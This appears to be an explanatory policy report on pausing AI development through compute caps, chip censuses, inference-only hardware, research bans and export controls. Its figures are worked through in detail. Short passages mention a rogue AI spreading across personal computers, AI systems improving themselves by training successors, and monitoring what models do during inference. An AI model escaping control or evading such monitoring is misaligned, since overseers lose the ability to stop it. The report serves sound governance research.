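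*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, grades possible technical responses by how ready they are. Governments could restrict new open-weight releases today without any technical obstacle. Models that run only on particular chips, and models that nobody can retrain for a forbidden purpose, do not yet exist even as working prototypes, and both measures would apply only to models that developers have yet to publish. The paper gives the same low grade to monitoring or restricting home computers.

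The paper's appendix on emergencies suggests what a forced recall might involve. For stopping a rogue AI system that has spread across personal computers, it lists shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons as subjects for research. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether even these measures would work, and no government would take them to remove Gemma 3.

### Restricting training, post-training and inference

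Barnett and colleagues write that authorities may need to be able to restrict training, post-training and inference to halt dangerous AI activities. They could restrict training through a compute threshold, for example. Restrictions on post-training would aim to keep anyone from making an existing model more capable, and restrictions on inference would aim to prevent misuse or stop AI systems from doing uncontrolled AI research. If dangerous models already exist, Barnett and colleagues argue, authorities have to concentrate on restricting inference, and restrictions on training matter less.

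The three versions of the scenario call for different combinations:

| Version | Training | Post-training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 freeze | Restrict | Restrict at the few companies with models near GPT-4 | Leave free, except for long reasoning that lifts a model past the limit |
| Return to GPT-4 level today | Restrict | Restrict everywhere | Stop for all existing models above the limit |
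| Freeze at today's frontier | Restrict | Restrict everywhere | Leave free, except for long reasoning and for models already judged dangerous |

Post-training would have been a smaller problem in 2023 because the open-weight models available to outsiders were weaker. Llama 2-70B, a leading open-weight model of that summer, scores 113 on Epoch AI's index, 13 points below the original GPT-4. DeepSeek's post-training of its V3 base model added nine points between the original V3 and the May 2025 version of R1. The same gain would have left Llama 2-70B four points below GPT-4.

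Today the starting point is much higher. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152, about 11 points below Claude Fable 5. Another gain of nine points would bring it within about two points of Fable 5 without a new pretraining run. A freeze at today's frontier therefore has to cover post-training of open-weight models too, even though it lets people keep using them.

Only a return to GPT-4 level requires authorities to stop all use of stronger models, and how far they could succeed depends on the danger they want to prevent. Large-scale automated AI research requires running many copies of a strong model at once, which takes a great many chips. If inspectors control the data centres, they can limit this even when the model's weights are freely available. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may need only one copy. Running one copy of the strongest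 open-weight models still takes a server with several expensive chips, or a heavily compressed version that runs slowly, but a GPT-4-class model can run on a gaming computer.

### Why most proposals leave existing models alone

Governments that agreed to return to GPT-4 level could switch off the closed models in their territory, shut down the commercial hosts of open-weight ones and keep the largest models out of inspected data centres. Most people and firms would then use weaker AI than they do today. This would have some value for safety, since the best closed models are months ahead of the open-weight ones and far more people use AI through a hosted service than on their own hardware. It would also remove much of the income that pays for larger models.

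But people willing to break the rules would keep systems well above GPT-4. Hospitals and software firms that obeyed would have to defend themselves with GPT-4-class tools against attackers running GLM-5.3. A closed-model recall would be easier to justify if open-weight models were still below GPT-4, as they were in 2023.

The five plans for a halt that Barnett and colleagues compare focus mainly on future systems rather than existing models. *A Narrow Path* proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades, and *Keep the Future Human* proposes limits on compute to prevent autonomous general systems smarter than people. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on states threatening to sabotage each other's most destabilising projects. Of the two plans Barnett and colleagues add, one would stop the production of new AI chips. The other would cap training compute after an emergency and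 restrict existing models only "if they pose a risk". In these plans the main danger comes from systems that do not exist yet, so there is less reason to attempt the much harder job of removing existing ones.

Most proposals now under discussion would also leave today's models in use. Pachocki's limits would apply only to models more advanced than current ones. Even PauseAI's proposal has no recall rule, so in practice today's models would remain the strongest in use. The civil-society moratorium of September 2026 is an exception because it would also cover deployment.

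Copies would remain a problem even if existing models stayed in use. Barnett and colleagues consider limits on access to models, including restrictions on open release, essential to most of the plans, because a model may be impossible to control once it has spread. Under a freeze at today's frontier, a company could still openly release a model just below the limit unless the agreement forbade it. If that model later proved dangerous, governments could not withdraw it, just as they cannot now withdraw the open-weight models stronger than GPT-4.

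## Why a fixed compute limit weakens as algorithms improve

DeepSeek-V3 showed that a cap at GPT-4's training compute does not hold models at GPT-4's capability. Legal models improve every year as researchers find better methods and data, while the compute a rule-breaker needs to train a GPT-4-level model shrinks towards amounts that nobody can monitor.

### The decay of a cap

Let *a* be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If the cap C equals GPT-4's training compute, then after t years:

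compute needed for GPT-4 level = C / aᵗ

value of a run at the cap, in original compute = C × aᵗ

If C is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, t is five years and *a* is 3, the divisor is 3⁵ = 243, and about 8 × 10²² FLOP would be enough to train a GPT-4-level model. If *a* is 6, the divisor is 7,776, and about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP would be enough. After the same five years, a legal run at the cap would match a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the original methods if *a* is 3, or 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP if *a* is 6. For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs up to 2025 at somewhat more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

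An H100 running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed completes about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so GPT-4's training compute equals about 1,600 H100-years. After five years, training a model with the same capability would take 6.5 H100-years if *a* is 3, or 0.2 H100-years (about 75 days on a single chip) if *a* is 6. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish the run in three months.

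| Years after the cap | FLOP needed if a = 3 | H100s for three months | FLOP needed if a = 6 | H100s for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,300 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,300 |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 2,100 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,060 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 700 | 5.6 × 10²³ | 180 |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²³ | 230 | 9.3 × 10²² | 29 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 78 | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 |
| 5 | 8.2 × 10²² | 26 | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1 |

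A regulator who lowered the cap every year to hold capability at GPT-4 level would oblige inspectors to look for ever smaller runs.

### Competing estimates of the yearly factor

Much of the later work starts from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. They did not count gains from post-training, which mattered much less then than it does now.

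Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from adding compute with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta had used the same methods and data throughout each generation. The average k was 0.168. Among the strongest models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

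a = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone would give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

By the same figures, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if a cap held compute constant, compared with 0.55 units for the frontier as a whole. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on this scale, so developers who never exceeded GPT-4's compute could reach GPT-5's level in about three and a half years. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached that level in about three years with half of GPT-4's compute, though its developers worked while others were training much larger models.

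A rule-breaker can copy what others have discovered, so C / aᵗ depends on how fast developers can catch up with an existing model. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on a common test index, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba and found that Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the compute.

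Catching up takes little compute partly because a strong model can produce training data for a new one, a technique known as distillation. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but does little to help developers exceed it. Scher's high figures therefore apply to C / aᵗ and much less to C × aᵗ.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, questioned the method in the comments on Scher's full post. The individual lines ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year, and he took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He added that developers tune newer models more closely to the tests, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with inference compute. Shah still agreed that a factor of 3 per year is too low for catching up, and his own forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a factor of about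 13.

Other methods give lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6 when the amount of data and model size are fixed. Anson Ho, who led both Epoch AI studies, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and calls it shoddy. His best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

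Models that have passed GPT-4 provide a rough check. DeepSeek-V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and used a sixth of its compute, which implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell 2.8-fold a year. This is a minimum, because V3 was clearly stronger. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in the same month as V3, scores above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index and used less than a twentieth of its compute, which implies a 5.8-fold fall a year. That figure may be too high, since Phi-4 was trained partly on machine-written text and users rated it slightly below GPT-4. Annual reductions of 3- to 6-fold therefore fit the record for GPT-4's level, although faster ones remain possible.

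### Would progress slow under a cap?

All these estimates come from years in which developers were also training larger and larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of the progress depended on that growth. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements had each made training less than twice as efficient, and all of them together had made it less than ten times as efficient.

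The advantage of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data.

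If most gains come from a few methods that help mainly in large runs, *a* should fall once training runs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which training compute limits how much better algorithms can help, so if compute stays fixed, capability eventually stagnates however good the algorithms become. But the paper also suggests that the finding may instead have arisen because developers were planning large runs and so came up with methods suited to them. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work below it.

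The experiments were also far below the scale that matters here. Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP per run and extrapolated to 10²³. They did not test improvements in data or post-training, and Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured progress. He points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

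A cap at GPT-4's compute would also leave room for many experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) summarises a study by Peter Barnett of MIRI, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. That is a 20,000th of GPT-4's compute. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so developers need bigger runs to find out which are worth keeping, but this cap would still allow test runs up to the size of GPT-4 itself.

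So *a* would probably fall during a long freeze, but there is little reason to expect it to reach 1. Even at Gundlach's low figure of 1.6, a three-month run for a GPT-4-level model would need fewer than 1,000 H100s after four years and fewer than 100 after nine. A freeze in 2023 would have slowed algorithmic progress the most, because nobody had a stronger model to learn from. Today, developers can get training data from open-weight models far stronger than GPT-4, whatever the cap.

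### The enforcement breaking point

How much better algorithms weaken a fixed compute limit depends on the smallest cluster that inspectors can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines the enforcement breaking point as the threshold at which a policy loses its effectiveness. It divides enforcement into keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, bringing new chips under control and finding hidden clusters. Inspectors can watch known chips individually, so a lower threshold makes that work more expensive but not impossible. New chips also remain traceable as long as only a few factories can make them, but the search for hidden clusters fails as the threshold falls.

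A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling plant looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, the facility fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s can be detected if nobody is hiding them, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

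On these numbers, a cap at GPT-4 level is already past the breaking point when it starts. A three-month run of GPT-4's size takes 6,300 H100s, and a developer willing to wait a year needs only 1,600. In 2023, the scarcity of these chips would have given some protection at first. It would give much less protection to a return to GPT-4 level today, because Phi-4's training compute equals about 300 H100s running for three months.

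Raising the cap gains time only in proportion to the logarithm of the increase. If the cap is five times higher, a run of that size reaches the breaking point ln 5 / ln *a* years later, which is 18 months if *a* is 3 and 11 months if *a* is 6. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times GPT-4's compute. That gains about three and a half years if *a* is 3 and just over two if *a* is 6. A freeze near today's frontier would therefore be easier to police than a return to GPT-4 level, but only temporarily.

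Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, the strictest of which is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level falls below that amount about four years after GPT-4's release if it shrinks by a factor of 3 each year (*a* = 3), and after about two and a half years if it shrinks by a factor of 6 (*a* = 6).

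If every new chip were controlled, inspectors would need to search for hidden clusters only once, at the start of an agreement. But any cluster they missed would become more useful as algorithms improved. A thousand hidden H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year (*a* = 3), then three years later a year of computing on the same chips would achieve as much as 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the original algorithms.

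### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists algorithmic progress among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett groups these developments into failures to track hardware, the erosion of training thresholds, the arrival of dangerous models, and political obstacles, and rates how reversible each one is. States that refuse inspections can change their minds, and AI companies can lose influence, but chips that have spread widely are hard to collect. Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

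As training methods improve, a stock of untracked chips too small to matter today may become large enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett writes that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train such a model. Training a dangerous model might initially take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it would take only a few, so governments would have to control far smaller clusters once it existed. Deleting the model would not remove this need, because its developer has no reliable way to prove to a rival state that no copy remains.

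Barnett is concerned with models that could cause large-scale harm or substantially speed up AI research, rather than with GPT-4 level itself. His plan would stop the training of such models but let people go on using existing ones, which he does not class as catastrophically dangerous. The decay formula still applies, but its starting value is the compute needed to train the first of these dangerous models. Nobody knows that amount, so nobody can calculate when it will fall below the breaking point.

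Barnett concludes that governments should act early, for example by tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. Uncertainty alone doesn't show that the window will close soon, and a government that acted on every such warning would take many unnecessary precautions. But his immediate proposals cost far less than a halt and would also help with pacing, so they need less certainty to justify them.

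### Restricting research

Barnett also expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. In his paper on verification, Scher examines how inspectors could check such limits, but deliberately leaves open what they should cover. He builds on a draft agreement that would ban some research and monitor related work. Likely candidates for a ban are research on making general-purpose models more capable, on training across many scattered clusters, and possibly on designing better AI chips. Work on improving training data might have to be included too.

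Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. For secret projects, he puts most weight on whistleblowers and intelligence work. Rewards for whistleblowers could be modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers and search premises. The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for interviews and for short-notice inspections that a state may not refuse, although no state has yet requested a short-notice inspection.

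Known AI laboratories would face closer checks. Software could scan their code and experiment records and report only apparent violations, which would protect trade secrets. Resident auditors could work at the laboratories, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at US nuclear power plants since 1978. Laboratories might also have to register research plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them.

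Inspectors could also examine the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that were unknown when the ban began. A secret group might discover a better algorithm with a handful of chips, but could not use it on a large monitored cluster without exposing itself. This check helps only while a forbidden run needs a large cluster, so algorithmic progress weakens it too.

Scher estimates that the people able to advance frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to monitor. He guesses informally that a credible ban would cut effort on this research to 1–10 per cent of its previous level. If the logarithm of *a* shrank in proportion to effort, a cut to 10 per cent would reduce *a* from 3 to about 1.12. After five years, training a GPT-4-level model would then still take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 8 × 10²². The real effect would probably be smaller, because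 the remaining researchers would concentrate on the most promising ideas, but even a much weaker effect would keep a cap effective for years longer.

### Free inquiry and automated research

A research ban would restrict what people may investigate and publish, including many who do not intend to build a dangerous system. American law has precedents in the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block the publication of certain patent applications. Both apply to narrower subjects than AI. A method that halves the cost of training a general-purpose model may do the same for a model that predicts protein structures, and researchers often cannot foresee where their work will lead. Google's researchers, for example, introduced the transformer in 2017 as a system for machine translation.

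Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these powers for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning authorities could draw the boundaries badly. He mentions a rule that would limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data, to keep the model from automating AI research. The rule would also make future models worse at ordinary programming. Longer pauses conflict more with free inquiry. A six-month halt does not need research limits, but a five-year cap that has to hold capability at one level probably does, and the authorities enforcing it would be under pressure to extend the limits from algorithms to data and chip design.

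Automated research would weaken interviews, whistleblower rewards and hiring records, which all depend on human researchers. Today a secret project needs both experts and chips. Scher argues that if AI systems could do most of the work, the project would need only chips and a sufficiently capable model. Inspectors would then have to screen what models do during inference, or allow chips to run only approved models. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but it works only on chips that inspectors know about, and inference takes relatively few chips.

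Automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas, and experts disagree about how much this would slow them down. Ho leans towards thinking it would slow them a lot, but he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a single year of automated AI research at about 15 per cent. Such a gain would cut GPT-4's original training compute to less than a week on one H100.

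Under a 2023 freeze, AI models could have done little to improve algorithms, since GPT-4 could manage only very short software tasks. If the world returned to GPT-4 level now, the models capable of this work would mostly be private copies of open-weight models. A freeze at today's frontier would leave the best models for AI research in everyday use, so its compute cap would hold only if inspectors could also control what those models work on.

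## Controlling the production and stock of AI chips

As algorithms improve, a forbidden training run needs fewer chips, so a pause depends more on how many AI chips exist and where they are. Chips are also easier to control than software. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post, argues for a moratorium on hardware because anyone can remove a model's safety training once its parameters are public. Governments would have to limit the production of new chips and account for those already sold. Limiting production would be easier because very few companies can make advanced AI chips.

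### The supply chain

Manufacturers print the finest circuits on a chip with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines for this, and it depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors that guide the light. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* describes a machine as big as a school bus that weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. (The article is from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want to stop the development of superintelligence.) One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a secret delivery would be difficult.

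The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. According to If Anyone Builds It, most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

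Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and those designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most frontier developers rent their chips from such companies.

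Inspectors could therefore watch a small number of sites: the plants that make memory and processors, the factories that package and test the chips, and those that assemble servers. They could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would let members buy AI chips fairly freely but restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly, because chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas a country that built factories and then left the treaty could keep making chips. Non-members could buy neither chips nor equipment, which would give states a reason to join.

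### The chips already sold

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s have been sold. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to 8 January 2026 and says these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes. Capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that it would grow more slowly, at 2.25-fold a year. At those two rates, the stock would reach 30 to 45 million H100-equivalents by December 2026.

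If AI chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of it is always less than a year old, and governments that wait another year to stop production will have more than three times as much to trace.

Epoch AI's total is an estimate of sales based on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents by their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software. A census would need the location of each chip, which sales estimates don't provide.

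How complete a census must be depends on the size of the training run it has to prevent. In the table, the 2023 stock comes from projecting Epoch AI's growth rate backwards. The chips needed for a forbidden run are the number that could train GPT-4, Phi-4 (for a return to GPT-4 level today) or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (for a freeze at today's frontier) in a year. The Astra figure is based on an estimate by William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who thinks training took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The figure also rests on the assumption that each chip was worth a little over two H100s.

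| Version | Stock in H100-equivalents | Needed for a forbidden run lasting a year | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 freeze | About 500,000 | 1,600 | 0.3% |
| Return to GPT-4 level today | 30–45 million | 75 | 0.0002% |
| Freeze at today's frontier | 30–45 million | About 100,000 | 0.2–0.3% |

A freeze at today's frontier therefore needs about as complete a census of chips as a 2023 freeze would have needed. No realistic census would be complete enough for a return to GPT-4 level. Even under a freeze at today's frontier, inspectors who found 99 per cent of the stock would miss three or four times the computing power needed for a secret Astra-sized run. A cheater would still have to gather the missing chips from many owners. This is becoming less of an obstacle because, as Barnett points out, frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train one model across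 scattered clusters.

In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian argues that the vast majority of chips would be easy to find. They are expensive, and businesses declare them to claim tax deductions, so there are records of their manufacture and sale. Their power use is another clue. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that 10,000 chips inside a mountain, running on diesel generators, would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need twenty.

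Tax records are less useful against smugglers and governments, which have no deductions to claim. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese authorities may know where many of these chips are and could register them under an agreement, but the United States would have no sales records to check the list against. Legal exports are also rapidly increasing the number of chips in smaller countries. Barnett concludes that smuggling and legal sales together could make it impossible to rule out large untracked stocks, and that nobody knows how much spread would be too much.

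### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. States would register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody used them for forbidden training, then phase them out as the new chips became available. Three of the researchers, the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, write in Mint that such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. Holliday says "maybe 10 years" in the Nautilus interview.

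An inference-only chip would run AI models but be impractically slow at training them. To answer a prompt, a chip passes data through the model in one direction. To train the model, it must also work backwards from each error, calculate how to adjust every parameter, and store the new values. Slowing only these extra steps is hard on a flexible chip, because the backward calculation also consists mostly of multiplying matrices. A chip with one model's parameters built into its circuits gives a stronger guarantee, since nobody can change those parameters.

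Chips with a model's parameters built in already exist. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that one of them, the Taalas HC1, achieved ten times the performance of a GPU, the general-purpose chip that Nvidia sells. These chips have had limited commercial appeal because developers replace frontier models quickly. A pause would remove that drawback. It would also let governments decide which model each new chip could run, including one no stronger than GPT-4, though existing GPUs could still run any model.

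Some inference-only chips could help a cheater post-train a reasoning model. Much of the computation in that training goes into generating attempts at problems, which is inference. A cheater could do that part on inference-only chips that can load new parameters, and update the parameters on a few hidden training chips. This would fail if the inference-only chips had their parameters built in, because they could not run the updated model.

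Even a chip that prevents all training does not stop a model's capabilities from growing. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that extra inference can lift even models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to frontier-level results, and cheap inference chips would make this more affordable. Holliday argues that inference-only chips would at least keep AI systems from improving themselves by training successors, though the systems could still use them to look for better algorithms.

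### Could it last ten years?

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday are confident that large-scale cheating could be detected, because going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and a cheater would have to pretend throughout that the chips were doing something else. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. All three accept that nobody may be able to detect a small model being trained on one computer.

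Falling compute requirements put a limit on this argument. If *a* is again the yearly factor of that fall, and a cheater can hide a cluster of fixed size, then

years of protection = ln(chips needed ÷ chips hidden) / ln *a*

Suppose an Astra-sized run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year and a cheater can hide 10,000, about the number at which detection becomes uncertain. Protection then lasts 2.1 years if *a* is 3, and 4.9 years if *a* is 1.6, Gundlach's low estimate. For protection to last ten years, *a* would have to stay below 1.26, or below 1.48 if the dangerous model needed five times as much compute as Astra.

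A ten-year pause therefore probably requires strict limits on research as well as on hardware. If a research ban reduced *a* to 1.12, the Astra-sized run would stay out of reach for about 20 years. Ending production also gives some protection that the formula leaves out, because hidden chips wear out and their owner could not easily replace them. A definition of AI chips based on high-bandwidth memory would leave gaming chips on sale, since they lack that memory, even though they can also train models.

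The plan also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is doing so. Fithian says the tools for checking existing chips are still being developed and will take time to become reliable, and the pause would depend on them until the old chips were gone. Mint, which he co-wrote, warns that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive census, that chip factories would need strict monitoring, and that leaders might lack patience. It also warns of a risk that the owners of approved models would gain a monopoly. To preserve some research, it suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

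### The Compute Pause Button and a full stop

The Al Ramiah and colleagues proposal for a "Compute Pause Button" would keep training-capable chips in production but restrict what their owners can do with them. It combines three kinds of control:

- Technical limits would sit in the hardware itself. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, need a renewable licence to keep working, run only approved models, or connect at full speed only to a fixed group of other chips.
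- Traceability would cover a chip's whole life, through monitoring of key materials, a global registry, records of each change of ownership, and checks on buyers' identities.
- Regulation would consist of export controls, production quotas and licences.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these controls to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. For example, a hardware limit doesn't restrict older chips that were made without it, so only a registry can cover them. They also compare enforcement to taxation. Withholding tax from wages prevents evasion in advance, as a licence built into a chip would prevent violations, and audits find the evasion that withholding missed. They acknowledge that several of the hardware limits are not ready for use and that the political will and institutions are still lacking.

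A full stop to AI chip production needs the least new technology. *If Anyone Builds It* describes it as simple to carry out, since inspectors would only have to watch a few key suppliers and confirm that the remaining factories made other kinds of chip. A full stop would also leave no new chips to divert. The book's draft treaty nevertheless allows monitored production, because running existing models on new chips has large benefits. It would stop production entirely only if monitoring it or preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

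| | Hardwired pause | Compute Pause Button | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Inference-only | Under quotas, with limits built in | None |
| Existing chips | Register, check, phase out | Register and trace | Locate and inspect |
| Technology still missing | Inference-only chips in large numbers, reliable checks on old chips | Tamper-proof limits and licences | Reliable checks on old chips |
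| Computing power for existing models | Can keep growing | Depends on the quota | Shrinks as chips wear out |

The difference in the last row affects security as well as income. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. If computing power keeps growing during such a pause, a party that secretly resumes development needs less time to reach the level at which development was paused. Inference-only chips would avoid much of this danger if they really cannot train models, while ordinary chips under a generous quota would add to it every year. A full stop would avoid the danger, but users would lose the most.

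### China and the record of export controls

Since 2022 the United States has tried to restrict China's supply of AI chips without its consent. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites the historian Chris Miller, who traces the controls to concern that AI progress depended on ever more computing power. Restricting chips this way is harder than it would be under a pause that China had joined, because China has a strong incentive to get around the controls.

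China has remained short of chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Yet China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes much of this performance to "drafting" behind American companies. Chinese laboratories train on the output of American models, adopt methods American companies have already tested, and obtain some chips through smugglers. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without an American leader to follow.

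These estimates support a joint pause at today's frontier, because a halt in the United States would also remove much of what Chinese developers learn from. They do not support a limit at GPT-4 level. If American owners held three-quarters of the January 2026 stock, a sixteenth of their share would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could repeat GPT-4's training more than 400 times a year, though an Astra-sized run would still occupy a seventh of them for a year.

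After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some observers concluded that the export controls had failed. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes a more cautious view: DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy, so the controls had not yet had their full effect. A pause that only stopped chip sales would face a similar delay, because rivals would keep the chips they had already bought. The hardwired pause therefore also needs a census and phase-out of existing chips.

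The controls also tested whether training could be restricted separately from inference. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the American limits, which aimed mainly at training, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes how the chip remained strong at inference. But the H20 was still a general-purpose chip, only weaker, so Chinese developers with enough of them could still train models. An inference-only chip would have to be designed to prevent training, and no export rule has yet required that.

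American policy has changed too often to show what steady controls would achieve. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that the Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China and later decided to allow them again. In 2026, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reported plans to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best. A decade-long pause would have to survive several changes of government in Washington and continued commercial pressure to sell chips.

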